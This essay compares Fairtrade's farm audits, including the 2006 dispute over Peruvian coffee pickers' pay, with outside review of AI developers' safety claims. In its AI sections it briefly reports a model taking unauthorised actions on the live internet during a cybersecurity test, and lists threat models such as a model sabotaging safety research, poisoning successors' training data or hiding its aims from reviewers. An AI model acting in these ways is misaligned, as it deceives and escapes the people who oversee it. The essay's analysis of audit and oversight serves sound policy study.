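# Fairtrade's monitoring claims and third-party audits of AI developers' safety claims

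## How Fairtrade certifies products and what AI developers claim about safety

Fairtrade certifies farm products such as coffee, cocoa, bananas and tea. Most of the farmers live in poorer countries and most of the shoppers in richer ones. Shoppers have no practical way of finding out what the growers earn, so they rely on the Fairtrade Mark instead. The mark depends on a written standard, an auditing company that checks farmers' groups and traders against that standard, and a licence to print the logo.

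Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, ask for a similar kind of trust. Companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI publish statements about how dangerous their models are and what they do to contain the danger, but hardly anyone outside has the access to check. A few outside organisations have started to test the models or review the statements.

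Food certifiers have audited producers' claims for decades, not always successfully. In 2006 the Financial Times reported that pickers on Fairtrade-certified coffee farms in Peru earned less than the legal minimum wage, and the head of the scheme replied that no certifier could check pay at all times. His reply raises the question of how much of a claim an auditor has observed, whether the audit is of a coffee farm or an AI company.

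### From the farm to the shelf

Fairtrade International, a non-profit association in Bonn, writes the standards and owns the mark. Three regional producer networks and more than 25 national organisations make up the wider system, and producers hold half the votes in the General Assembly, its highest decision-making body. Fairtrade International's *Public System Report* (2026) states that about 2 million small farmers and workers in 68 countries "benefit from" more than 37,000 certified products. This count shows the size of the scheme but not whether those people are better off for being in it.

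A supermarket's bag of washed arabica (beans separated from the fruit with water before drying) starts with a farmer who works a few hectares, probably with hired pickers at harvest time, and who belongs to a cooperative. The cooperative pools its members' beans and sells them to an exporter or directly to an importer abroad. A roaster buys from the importer, and the supermarket buys from the roaster.

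FLOCERT, the auditing company, certifies the cooperative after an initial audit and audits it again on a three-year cycle. It also certifies the traders who handle the coffee, except in Japan, where a separate body, Fairtrade Label Japan, certifies local traders. The company that sells the finished packet must then sign a royalty-bearing agreement with Fairtrade International or one of the national organisations before it may print the mark.

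FLOCERT checks that everyone in the supply chain has met the standards, and in Britain the Fairtrade Foundation licenses the mark "to reassure consumers that this has happened", according to its *What Fairtrade does*. "This" could refer to the checking, which is what FLOCERT knows about directly, or to the meeting of the standards. A shopper will almost certainly take it the second way, as does Fairtrade International, which says the mark signals that a product "has been produced and traded in compliance with" its standards.

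At the farm level, the cooperative holds the certificate. Fairtrade has one standard for small producers' organisations, whose members farm their own plots and decide together how to run the group, and another for hired labour, meaning plantations where a company employs the workforce. Plantation owners must respect workers' right to join a union and bargain collectively, and must meet health and safety rules. Tea can come from either kind of producer, but coffee can come only from small producers' organisations.

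Fairtrade International applies the small-producer standard to the group "as an organisation" and not to its individual members. FLOCERT therefore certifies the cooperative, and a seasonal coffee picker is linked to the certificate only through the member farmer who employs her.

### The minimum price and the premium

Unlike most other sustainability labels, Fairtrade regulates what buyers pay. They must pay the cooperative at least the Fairtrade Minimum Price, which matters only when the market price falls below it. They also pay the Fairtrade Premium, a fixed sum per pound on top of the selling price. The cooperative's members decide how to spend the premium, for example on a warehouse or a school. On a plantation, a committee that includes workers' representatives decides.

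In July Fairtrade International (2026) announced a new floor for washed arabica, which makes up more than 80 percent of all Fairtrade coffee. For contracts signed from 1 December 2026 it is $2.00 a pound, up from $1.80. The premium stayed at $0.20 and the supplement for organic beans at $0.40. For ordinary beans, then, the buyer's minimum bill per pound is:

*the market price or $2.00, whichever is higher, plus $0.20*

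Coffee traders count in sacks of 60 kilograms, or about 132 pounds. If the market price fell to $1.50 a pound, the cooperative would still receive about $265 a sack, plus $26 in premium. At a market price of $2.50, the floor has no effect, and the cooperative receives about $331 a sack plus the same premium. The second case is currently the normal one. When Fairtrade International made its announcement, the coffee price had not dropped below $2.00 since March 2024, so the premium was the part of the scheme that was giving cooperatives extra money. Coffee cooperatives earned more than €57 million from it in 2024.

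Fairtrade based its minimum price for coffee on production costs that 57 cooperatives in 13 countries reported for the 2023–2024 season. Its staff adjusted the figures for inflation and exchange rates, and about 600 producers, traders and others commented on the proposals. A committee with equal numbers of producer and commercial representatives set the price. The minimum protects producers if the market crashes but does not guarantee them a decent living. *Fairtrade Minimum Price for Coffee* (2026), Fairtrade International's question-and-answer sheet for the trade, refers buyers to a separate set of voluntary "Living Income Reference Prices" for that purpose.

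The same sheet gives an example of how exact the price rules can be. If a buyer and a cooperative sign a contract on 1 November 2026 but leave the price open until 1 January 2027, the old minimum price of $1.80 applies because they signed before the changeover. An auditor can check this at a desk using two dates and a number.

Fairtrade's minimum price for coffee does not fix the farmer's payment or the picker's wage. In the price table that Fairtrade International (2026) issued with the announcement, the minimum prices for coffee are "FOB" ("free on board"), meaning they apply to coffee loaded onto a ship at the port of export. The cooperative deducts its processing and transport costs before paying the farmer, and the farmer pays the pickers out of what is left.

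### What an AI developer publishes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes safety claims in three kinds of document: a safety framework, system cards for new models, and periodic risk reports.

A safety framework is a company's own set of rules for catastrophic risk. The company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions it will take once a model has them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have also built on these frameworks.

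In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its existing protections for models that could significantly help a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make a chemical or biological weapon. These protections include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says they will stay at least as robust as the first set it built.

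Anthropic writes the safety policy it must comply with, and has issued nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026. Before a major rewrite in February 2026, it had committed to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, and says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One argument for this change is that a careful company that stops while careless ones carry on may make nobody safer. But anyone checking the company's compliance has to ask which version of the promise to check against. A coffee cooperative has a voice in Fairtrade's standards through its regional network, but it can't rewrite them itself when the market changes.

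A developer reports its tests and safeguards in a system card released with a new model. Many of the important claims are about what the model can't do. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, which was essentially the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But Anthropic also acknowledged in the system card that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An outsider who wanted to confirm the claim would therefore have to review judgement calls as well as scores.

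The risk report is the newest of the three. In it, Anthropic argues for a view of how much danger its models pose in total, given its precautions, whereas a system card covers a single model. Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months. Each has to cover all the models the company has released, plus any it uses only internally that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models.

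Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the third is that "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic's February report listed eight ways a misaligned model might do serious harm, including deliberately doing poor safety research and poisoning its successors' training data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its overall estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" between the two reports, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

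The third claim, that a fault nobody has found probably doesn't exist, is an odd one to ask anyone to vouch for. Nothing in the coffee contract is like this. Even the picker's wage, which may be hard to check, is a sum of money paid on a particular day.

### Who does the checking

Four outside bodies matter most on the AI side. METR, a non-profit research group in California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks AI agents can complete on their own, and reviews developers' arguments about risk. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests whether models deceive the people who supervise them. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs its own tests of dangerous abilities, including hacking. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce, tests models for risks to national security.

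Some outside evaluators work very closely with the model. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests. The model was running without its usual cyber safeguards and had deliberately been given internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Other evaluations examine the company as much as the model. In the pilot exercise reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they use internally.

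People who work in certification classify checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself, as when a cooperative's manager inspects the members' farms or a developer tests its own model. In a second-party check, the customer examines the supplier, as when a roaster sends someone to inspect the cooperative or a bank tests a model before giving it access to customers' accounts. In a third-party check, the examiner is neither the seller nor the buyer. FLOCERT's *Our Approach to Credibility* lists "a three-party relationship" first among the requirements for assurance, and Fairtrade International describes its audits as third-party.

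A risk report is a first-party document by this measure, since Anthropic's own experts draft it and its chief executive approves it. The August report includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", which is also a first-party review. METR and Apollo Research count as third parties when they review a company's claims. The government institutes mostly do too, though governments also buy AI models, which makes the institutes' third-party status less clear.

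An audit also differs from an evaluation, though people who write about AI often confuse the two. An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. The closest equivalent in the coffee trade is a laboratory test that measures pesticide residue on a sample of beans. An audit checks whether a claim is true or an organisation has kept to a rule; FLOCERT defines its own as a process "to gather evidence, aimed at assessing fulfilment of certain standards". The laboratory result may be part of that evidence, but someone still has to find out where the sample came from and whether the rest of the crop was like it. Similarly, a test of how well a model can hack gives an auditor some evidence, but doesn't establish whether the company has the safeguards it describes.

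Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, the company is to commission a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic also aims to have outside experts read private, nearly unredacted versions of its risk reports and publish their views on the argument. The company acknowledges that this second kind of review has no well-established organisations or procedures, and says "we are approaching it as an experiment".

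The first results show that "independent reviews" can differ greatly in how much evidence they use. For METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

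Both are third-party reviews of the same report from the same organisation, and METR states at the top of each what the reviewers had to work with. A bag of coffee has no room for such a note, and the Fairtrade logo is the same whether FLOCERT's auditor visited the cooperative last month or the year before.

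## The 2006 dispute over Fairtrade's ability to monitor coffee farms

On 8 September 2006 the Financial Times published a short report from Lima by Hal Weitzman, and the next day it published a longer article by him. The short report, *‘Fair’ coffee workers paid below minimum wage*, alleged that certified farms in Peru, the world's largest exporter of Fairtrade coffee, were paying pickers less than the legal minimum. It also alleged that people in the supply chain were passing off uncertified coffee as Fairtrade, and that one certified association was growing part of its coffee in protected rainforest.

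Weitzman's longer article, *Bitter cost of 'fair trade' coffee* (2006), also reported a complaint from inside the trade that Fairtrade misled consumers about its ability to monitor production. Luuk Zonneveld responded on Fairtrade's behalf in both articles. He was managing director of Fairtrade Labelling Organizations International (FLO), as Fairtrade International was then called.

### What the pickers earned

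Weitzman visited five Fairtrade-certified smallholdings. Each took on between 12 and 20 casual pickers for the harvest and gave them food and somewhere to sleep. Peru's minimum wage for casual farm work was 16 soles a day, about $5, and a farmer who housed and fed the pickers could deduct 30 percent. The least a picker could lawfully take home was therefore:

*16 soles − 4.80 soles (30 percent) = 11.20 soles a day*

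Four of the five farms paid 10 soles a day, which was 1.20 soles (about 11 percent) below the legal minimum. The fifth paid 12 soles, which was legal. An underpaying farm with 12 to 20 pickers could have made up the difference for 14.40 to 24 soles a day, or roughly $4.50 to $7.50.

One of the pickers, Coronel Vasquez Bernardino, was 25 and came from a village in the northern highlands, where there was no farm work in the summer. He worked from 6 a.m. to 4.30 p.m. for 10 soles and slept on the floor of a wooden barn with 17 other labourers. The longer extract in NextBillion's *The bitter cost of ‘fair trade’ coffee* (2006) mentions one trickling tap outside and a toilet that was a hole in the ground behind black sacking. The 4.80 soles paid for this lodging and meals. Vasquez still called it good work, because some coffee farmers paid only eight soles. He didn't know that his pay was below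 the legal minimum or that the coffee he picked carried a Fairtrade stamp, so he was very unlikely to complain to the certifier.

Five farms is a tiny sample. According to Fairtrade Labelling Organizations International's *Building Trust* (2006), the scheme had certified 508 producer organisations, covering about a million families, by the end of 2005. Even if Weitzman had chosen his five farms at random, finding that four underpaid would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with anything from 28 to 99 percent of certified farms underpaying.

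Eduardo Montauban, the head of the Peruvian Coffee Chamber, a private exporters' group, told Weitzman that "no one in the industry" paid the minimum wage because producers couldn't afford to. His remark supports the idea that underpayment was common, but it is a sweeping claim from one man, and exporters have an interest in cheap coffee. The visits do at least show that a farm could be Fairtrade-certified and still pay its pickers less than the legal minimum.

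### The mills and the forest

The allegation about uncertified coffee depends on Weitzman's sources, most of whom were anonymous. Geoff Watts of Intelligentsia Coffee, a Chicago roaster, said on the record that he had seen falsification in Peru and other countries. His company had recently stopped working with Fairtrade, so he knew the system but may also have had a grievance.

The most striking claim came from an unnamed "industry source", who reported visiting ten mills the year before and said that all ten had sold uncertified coffee to cooperatives as certified. Weitzman visited farms himself, but for the mills he relied on this source, whose motives readers can't judge. Some later accounts wrongly say that the newspaper's own reporter visited the mills, which would make the evidence much stronger. Weitzman wrote that it was impossible to gauge the extent of the fraud, although the cases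 he heard about came from several growing regions. Zonneveld said that FLO had detected "anomalies" but that any falsification was limited.

FLO was in a poor position to know. Until 2005, exporters and importers hired their own accountants to audit their reports of Fairtrade purchases and sales. FLOCERT then began inspecting the companies on site. It carried out 19 inspections in the first year and planned about 180 for 2006. Zonneveld's assurance was therefore weaker evidence than it would have been a few years later, though this doesn't show that fraud was widespread.

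The evidence about the forest was better but covered only one case. A Canadian NGO, which Weitzman did not name, had used satellite mapping and found that a certified association had illegally planted about a fifth of its coffee in protected forest. Others could repeat that work with the same images and a map of the association's fields. Zonneveld would not comment on the case. He said that FLO had introduced environmental standards that year and that its earlier guidelines "weren't very significant", which suggests that the association could have obtained its certificate without anyone at Fairtrade closely checking where the coffee grew.

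### What Fairtrade had told the public

Watts thought the way Fairtrade promoted itself was "a little irresponsible" and said the certifiers needed an external watchdog. Whether the charge was fair depends on what Fairtrade was promising at the time. FLO had set out much of this in *Building Trust*, its 2005-06 annual report, published on 13 July, eight weeks before Weitzman's first article.

In the report, Fairtrade Labelling Organizations International (FLO) repeated the mark's claim that it "guarantees a better deal for Third World producers". FLO also said that FLOCERT was ensuring "the maximum guarantee for consumers" and that the certification system was "absolutely independent from any biased interest", although FLO owned all of FLOCERT. It ended a passage on inspections by telling consumers that they "can be sure" the mark would continue to stand for trust and integrity. Zonneveld,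 who had signed one of the report's introductory essays, told Weitzman in September that the certification system "is not fool- and leak-proof".

This would not have surprised anyone who had read the whole report, in which FLO disclosed that its inspectors had found 261 certified producers and traders in breach of the minimum standards in 2005, far more than it had expected. Of these, 248 corrected the breaches and kept their certificates. FLOCERT's director called this "a huge success", since the aim was to get producers to fix their problems rather than to expel them. That is a defensible way to run a scheme for poor farmers, and FLO deserves credit for publishing the number. But it means that a certified group was sometimes still fixing a breach, which most people would not expect from a "guarantee".

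The report also gives some support to Weitzman's sources who said that the certifiers' capacity had fallen behind demand. FLOCERT had 50 inspectors in the producer countries, including many of the 21 it had hired and trained during the year, and over 400 new groups had applied for certification in 2005.

Fairtrade's British arm, the Fairtrade Foundation, was already aware of the danger of promising too much. Its *Annual Report and Financial Statements* for 2006 lists its priorities for 2005 and 2006, which included "Stressing the guarantee of the Mark without ever over claiming" and considering the best option for external verification of Fairtrade certification. The Foundation had therefore planned to consider something like Watts's watchdog before he asked for it in the newspaper.

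Fairtrade could also say that it had never promised anything about Vasquez. It guaranteed a better deal to "producers", and in a coffee cooperative the producers are the farmers. I doubt many shoppers drew this distinction, and the advertising did not help them draw it. *Hidden Hands in Fair Trade* (Luetchford, 2007), a study of the coffee harvest in Costa Rica, argued that fair trade marketing concentrates on the independent smallholder, which draws attention away from the landless labourers who pick much of the crop.

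### Zonneveld's reply

Zonneveld told Weitzman, "No certifier is able to check that at no time are workers paid below ..." He added that the issue came up everywhere, because poor people struggle to pay their workers fairly.

He was literally right, since a certifier can't post someone on every farm every day of the harvest, but "at no time" is a much higher standard than his critics were asking for. Weitzman learned by visiting the farms that ten soles was the ordinary daily rate on four of them. A certifier could do the same on a sample of farms if it went during the harvest, when there were pickers to ask. The Rainforest Alliance, an American certifier that gave similar guarantees, admitted that it had missed the low pay because its audit took place outside the harvest.

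The founder of one Fairtrade-certified producer in Peru went further, saying there was no way to enforce or monitor what a small farmer in a remote rural area pays temporary workers. If that is true, no certifier should promise anything about those wages, and better-timed visits would not help much, since a farmer could quote the legal wage to the inspector and pay a different one.

Zonneveld also maintained that low pay was not systemic in the coffee sector. This seems to conflict with his remark that the issue came up everywhere. To know this, he would have needed pay figures from an adequate sample of farms at harvest time, but he cited none in either article.

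Zonneveld's better argument was about poverty. According to the producer's founder, many of the farmers earned less than the minimum wage themselves, and Zonneveld wanted to ask why there were casual labourers at all and what Fairtrade could do to help. Those are reasonable questions for a development organisation, and the pickers might have lost their jobs under stricter policing. But the farmers' poverty only explains why they underpaid the pickers. It doesn't settle whether Fairtrade should have told shoppers that this could happen.

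Owen Barder responded to the newspaper's report in a blog post, *Fair trade coffee workers paid below minimum wage*. He called certification "somewhat haphazard and untransparent" and urged FLO to set clearer standards and enforce them. One of his readers replied that enforcement would face the same sort of problems the newspaper had reported.

### Whether the farms had broken a Fairtrade rule

The Fairtrade Foundation was less apologetic than Zonneveld. In a report carried by 3BL Media, it said that inspections did find irregularities but that these were "only occasionally serious". It said the system was designed to detect and stop them, "and that is why the public can feel reassured". It promised to examine the allegations but noted that similar reports had been wrong in the past. However, the newspaper had discovered that four farms were paying an unlawful wage, and no one reported that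 the inspections had found this.

Peter Gaynor, executive director of Fairtrade Mark Ireland, gave the fullest reply the following summer in *Fairtrade*, a letter to the Irish Examiner. He explained that workers hired directly by a farmers' organisation had to receive the legal minimum wage and that Fairtrade inspected for this. The rule was looser for temporary workers hired by an individual small farmer, who had to share any benefits of Fairtrade with them and improve their conditions over time.

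Weitzman had written that the farms were breaking Fairtrade's standards. On Gaynor's account, they were breaking Peruvian law but not necessarily any Fairtrade rule about wages. An inspector could have recorded pay of 10 soles during the harvest and had no non-conformity to report. Zonneveld's defence was that FLO couldn't always see what pickers earned, whereas Gaynor's was that FLO didn't require the minimum wage for these pickers. Gaynor's version is arguably worse for shoppers, because more inspections would not have solved the problem.

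The standard seems to have been written for a different sort of farm from the one where Vasquez worked, whose owners grew 20 hectares of coffee. Researchers quoted by Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog, later criticised Fairtrade's rules for crops like coffee for the "erroneous assumption" that families did nearly all the work themselves.

Gaynor also defended the farmers by writing that they paid 25 percent more than the pickers could get elsewhere. This matches what Vasquez said, since 10 soles is 25 percent more than eight, although only "some" farmers paid eight. Gaynor added that the farms sold just 10 to 15 percent of their crop on Fairtrade terms, so they had little extra money to share. He concluded that consumers should buy more Fairtrade products.

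He may have been right that this would help, but the same pickers pick the whole crop, and they earn the same 10 soles for the tenth of it that is sold as Fairtrade. A board member of a certified Peruvian producer had raised a similar problem with Weitzman, asking how a certifier could guarantee the way every bag was produced when it couldn't promise to buy all of a cooperative's coffee.

### What changed afterwards

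Fairtrade sent a group to Peru to investigate straight after the article appeared, according to *After Fairtrade abuses Corp remains committed to its beans* (2006), which cites the Financial Times. The piece ran in The Georgetown Voice, a student newspaper. Georgetown University's student-run coffee shops had switched entirely to Fairtrade the year before, and their chief executive stood by the decision.

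The Fairtrade Foundation's public claims did not become more cautious. On 27 February 2007 its director, Harriet Lamb, told a committee of British MPs that the independent Fairtrade Mark was "the only way we can have reassurance that a product really is fair" (International Development Committee, *Select Committee on International Development Minutes of Evidence*, 2007). In written evidence, the Foundation said that over 80 percent of people who bought Fairtrade products rated the independent guarantee as fairly or very important. It also said that FLO's liaison officers, who help producers deal with problems inspectors find, could give each group about one day a year, when the groups needed 10 to 20.

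In a supplementary memorandum, the Fairtrade Foundation (2007) explained that FLO did not certify factories and other employers of hired labour in China because legal restrictions there prevented FLOCERT from auditing allegations of abuse and limited workers' freedom of association. The Foundation did not think it "credible" to certify workplaces when it could not ensure that they met the standard. That principle seems right to me, but it raises a problem for certifying coffee. The cases differ, since nothing in Peruvian law stopped inspectors from talking to pickers. But if Zonneveld and the producer's founder were right about how little a certifier could find out, Fairtrade could not ensure the pickers' wages either.

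Zonneveld left Fairtrade Labelling Organizations International (FLO) in 2007. His parting message appears in its 2006-07 annual report, *Shaping Global Partnerships*, published on 8 August that year. He complained that most of the past year's critical stories about Fairtrade were "so superficially researched" that they showed only a small part of the picture or were plainly wrong. He did not mention Peru or say which stories he meant.

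FLO did make changes in these years, though its reports don't present them as a response to the Financial Times, and the ones they describe would have done little for someone in Vasquez's position:

- On 1 January 2006, before the dispute, a revised standard for plantations came into force. It made the committee that spends the premium accountable to all the workers, including temporary ones. Coffee from smallholdings fell outside it.
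- On 25 May 2007 the three regional producer networks became full members of FLO, after a change to its constitution the previous November. Seasonal pickers on small farms had no network of their own.
- During 2007 FLO's board agreed to raise the minimum price for arabica coffee from June 2008. This fits the argument that farmers underpaid because they were poor, but no rule obliged a farmer to pass the increase on.

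The most relevant change was in how Fairtrade Labelling Organizations International (FLO) described its monitoring. *Building Trust* had said that inspectors "regularly visit the producer organizations". *An Inspiration for Change*, FLO's annual report for 2007, explained that many of these organisations had hundreds or even thousands of members, which made it "impossible for the auditor to visit every single farm". FLOCERT therefore audited the organisation itself and made random checks on a sample of farmers. A full audit took from four days to six or seven weeks. Inspectors came once a year, although groups with an excellent record over many years could have a desk review in place of some visits.

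It is unclear from the report how much of this was new and how much was existing practice that FLO was now explaining. FLO had also expected to be formally recognized by the end of 2006 under ISO 65, the international standard for certification bodies. In the 2007 report, it said that the system followed that standard's requirements.

This passage is much franker than the account FLO had published eight weeks before Weitzman's articles, but it still begins by saying that FLOCERT, by checking compliance, "ensures that relevant social and environmental standards are met".

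## Which promises can be turned into checks

An auditor can't mark a promise like "a better deal for producers" true or false, so FLOCERT first has to break each Fairtrade standard into smaller statements, which it calls compliance criteria and describes as "verifiable control points". The July edition of FLOCERT's *Public Compliance Criteria List* (2026) for small producers' organisations is 253 pages long.

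Most criteria are scored on a scale of up to five ranks, where 1 and 2 are non-conformities and 3 to 5 are passes. A cooperative must meet every "core" criterion, and breaching a "major" one may bring sanctions. On "development" criteria, which cover gradual improvement, it needs only an average score of 3, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

A check usually covers less than the promise it is based on. A cooperative has to tell its members what Fairtrade offers them and what it obliges them to do, but it passes if it has told half of them. The decision to join Fairtrade must be democratic and informed, and the auditor judges this largely from minutes, signatures and whether enough members attended the meeting. FLOCERT treats a failed criterion as a breach of the standard behind it, but a pass doesn't prove that the cooperative has done everything the standard was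 meant to achieve.

### Four Fairtrade requirements

The price a buyer pays a coffee cooperative leaves the best evidence. The two must sign a contract that states the volume, price, premium and payment terms, and the buyer is responsible for getting it right. The cooperative keeps its own record of each Fairtrade sale. The buyer also reports the sale in Fairtrace, an online system, where the cooperative has to verify it. An auditor can therefore check whether the buyer agreed to at least $2.00 a pound by comparing records from two businesses with opposite interests in the price.

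All these records could still be false if both sides agreed to lie. A cooperative desperate for a sale might accept $2.00 on paper and hand back 20 cents in cash. Or it might sell the same buyer uncertified coffee at a discount, which would be harder to catch because both contracts would be genuine. The temptation is greatest when the market price is far below the minimum.

Matching volumes is mostly arithmetic. A cooperative may sell only its members' coffee as Fairtrade, so it shouldn't sell more than they delivered. FLOCERT requires it to record each delivery with the member's name, the date, the volume and the price the member received. A cooperative can still pass with mistakes of up to 2 percent of sales. A mix-up of 2 to 10 percent is scored as rank 2, and anything larger, or any deliberate substitution, as rank 1.

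For cocoa, cane sugar, fruit juice and tea, this arithmetic can replace physical separation. Under mass balance, a factory may mix certified and uncertified cocoa as long as the amount sold as Fairtrade doesn't exceed the equivalent of what the members produced. A chocolate bar with the mark may therefore contain none of their cocoa. Fairtrade is then promising only that its farmers sold a certain amount, which is much easier to check than whether they grew what is in the bar.

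Fairtrade coffee has to be kept separate from other coffee, and the weak point in checking this is the harvest estimate. Suppose a cooperative estimates that its members will pick 1,000 sacks and they pick only 900. It could buy 100 sacks from outsiders, put members' names on the receipts and sell 1,000 sacks, and its totals would still match. Coffee cooperatives must now compare each member's sales with that member's estimated production and have measures ready for anyone who sells too much. This should expose a farmer who delivers twice the estimate, but not a cooperative that inflates the estimates.

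A rule that takes effect in January 2027 will require coffee cooperatives to have location data for every member's plot, and mapped boundaries for plots larger than four hectares. This may help, because anyone who knows a plot's area can judge whether its reported harvest is plausible without relying on the cooperative's estimate.

Pickers' pay is much harder to check. According to Gaynor's 2007 account, Fairtrade did not require small farmers to pay pickers the minimum wage. FLOCERT now has a core criterion that there should be "no indications" that a cooperative or its members are breaking national law on subjects the standard covers, which include labour conditions. Four farms paying 10 soles a day should therefore count against their cooperative today if the auditor finds out.

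The wording is similar for forced labour, child labour and physical abuse. The standard forbids them outright, but a cooperative passes if the auditor "found no indication" of them from interviews and local knowledge. A cooperative can therefore pass the forced labour criterion when the auditor has no evidence either way, although it would fail the contracts criterion if it had no contract to show for a sale. FLOCERT does guard against the most obvious way to exploit this, since a cooperative that deliberately denies auditors confidential interviews with workers fails a separate, major criterion.

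Pickers' pay can be recorded in writing. In the Dominican Republic, FLOCERT requires cooperatives or their members to record the employment dates and pay rates of all workers, including casual ones. But the employer's side writes these records. If Vasquez's employer had kept one, he could have paid 10 soles and written down 11.20. Only the pickers could have contradicted him, and by the time of the audit they might have gone home to their villages, hoping for work on the same farm next year.

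On plantations, such as those that grow tea or flowers, Fairtrade requires a committee with a majority of elected workers to control the premium. Managers sit on it as non-voting advisers, but they can block spending that would break the rules. An auditor can use the committee's minutes, election records and invoices, along with bank statements, to trace the money from the buyer to what it paid for, such as a new school roof.

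It is much harder to establish that the workers chose the roof. People who depend on a manager for their jobs may vote for whatever he suggests, and the minutes would look the same as if they had voted freely. An auditor could interview the workers in private, but they would have the same reason to be careful about what they said.

### Why trade leaves better evidence than work

FLOCERT's audit rules reflect this difference. *Fairtrade Assurance*, the public manual for its certification system, allows routine remote audits of some traders, using documents and video calls. These are mainly traders who use mass balance or never store or process the product. For producers, the manual calls on-site audits "an indispensable tool" and allows fully remote ones only in circumstances such as wars, natural disasters and epidemics. If a region remains too dangerous to visit, FLOCERT accepts remote audits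 for at most three years in a row and then withdraws the certificate.

An auditor can check a sale more easily than a day's picking, because both businesses in a sale keep records that are still there when the auditor arrives. The picking is over long before the audit, and though the employer may have written something down, the worker probably didn't.

But forest clearing on farms is easier to check because it stays visible in satellite images for years. That is how the Canadian NGO found the coffee in protected Peruvian rainforest in 2006. FLOCERT now requires that coffee growers have cleared no forest for farmland since the end of 2018. A cooperative passes if it has no open deforestation alerts, or if the auditor has looked into the alerts and not confirmed them. Whether anyone other than the farmer has a lasting record of an event therefore matters more than where it happened.

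### Sorting the claims of AI developers

AI developers' safety claims can be sorted in the same way, by who produces the evidence and what evidence would prove the claim false.

Claims about procedure are the easiest to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, requires a model to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A single model that moved without a review would prove the claim false. An auditor could compare the review dates with the dates the models moved, much as with a coffee contract, except that OpenAI writes both sets of dates.

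A company can also follow a procedure and ignore its results. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders "can approve or reject these recommendations". Leaders who rejected every recommendation would still have followed that part of the procedure.

A stated test result is also easy to check if an outsider can repeat the test. OpenAI has built a system to stop a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November announcement. An auditor could choose running jobs at random, give the order and time how long the output takes to stop. If it took 40 seconds in any of them, that would refute the claim.

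Scores on tests of ability need more care, because they depend on the conditions. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem on any one attempt. If it gets one attempt at each, it will score about 30 percent. If it gets ten independent attempts and any success counts, it will score:

*1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 percent*

Both scores would be true, but to interpret either one, an auditor has to know the number of attempts, the tools the model had, and whether it had seen the questions in training. AI audits could still do much better than farm audits here, because an auditor with access to a saved model can run the same test a thousand times, while nobody can repeat a July morning on a Peruvian coffee farm.

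Showing that a safeguard resists misuse is harder, because attackers choose their own methods. An auditor could check Anthropic's promise not to weaken its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons by trying the same attacks on the original classifiers and the current ones. If the current ones let more attacks through, Anthropic would have broken its promise. But Anthropic may have trained the current classifiers to stop those attacks, so passing the test would not show that they stop other attacks as well as the originals did.

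If testers try 1,000 attacks and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a million real attempts would produce about 3,000 successes. The calculation assumes that real attackers are no more skilful than the testers, which seems optimistic for a safeguard against people who want to build weapons.

How well an auditor can check a claim about a dangerous ability depends largely on whether the developer says the model has the ability or lacks it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, announced that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could prove this to an auditor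 by having the model do it.

No demonstration can prove that a model lacks an ability. One convincing example would refute Anthropic's claim in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But if an auditor tried to produce one and failed, the model might lack the ability, or the auditor might have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. OpenAI at first said only that Astra might reach the critical level and became more confident after further tests, so a company that wanted to report less danger could stop testing sooner.

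Claims about a model's hidden aims are even harder to check. Anthropic's claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely resembles the forced-labour criterion, because the main evidence for it is that nobody has found any. Finding such misalignment would count heavily against the claim, but one would expect to find none whether the model had no bad aims or hid them well. METR's reviewers also had only Anthropic's own report to work from.

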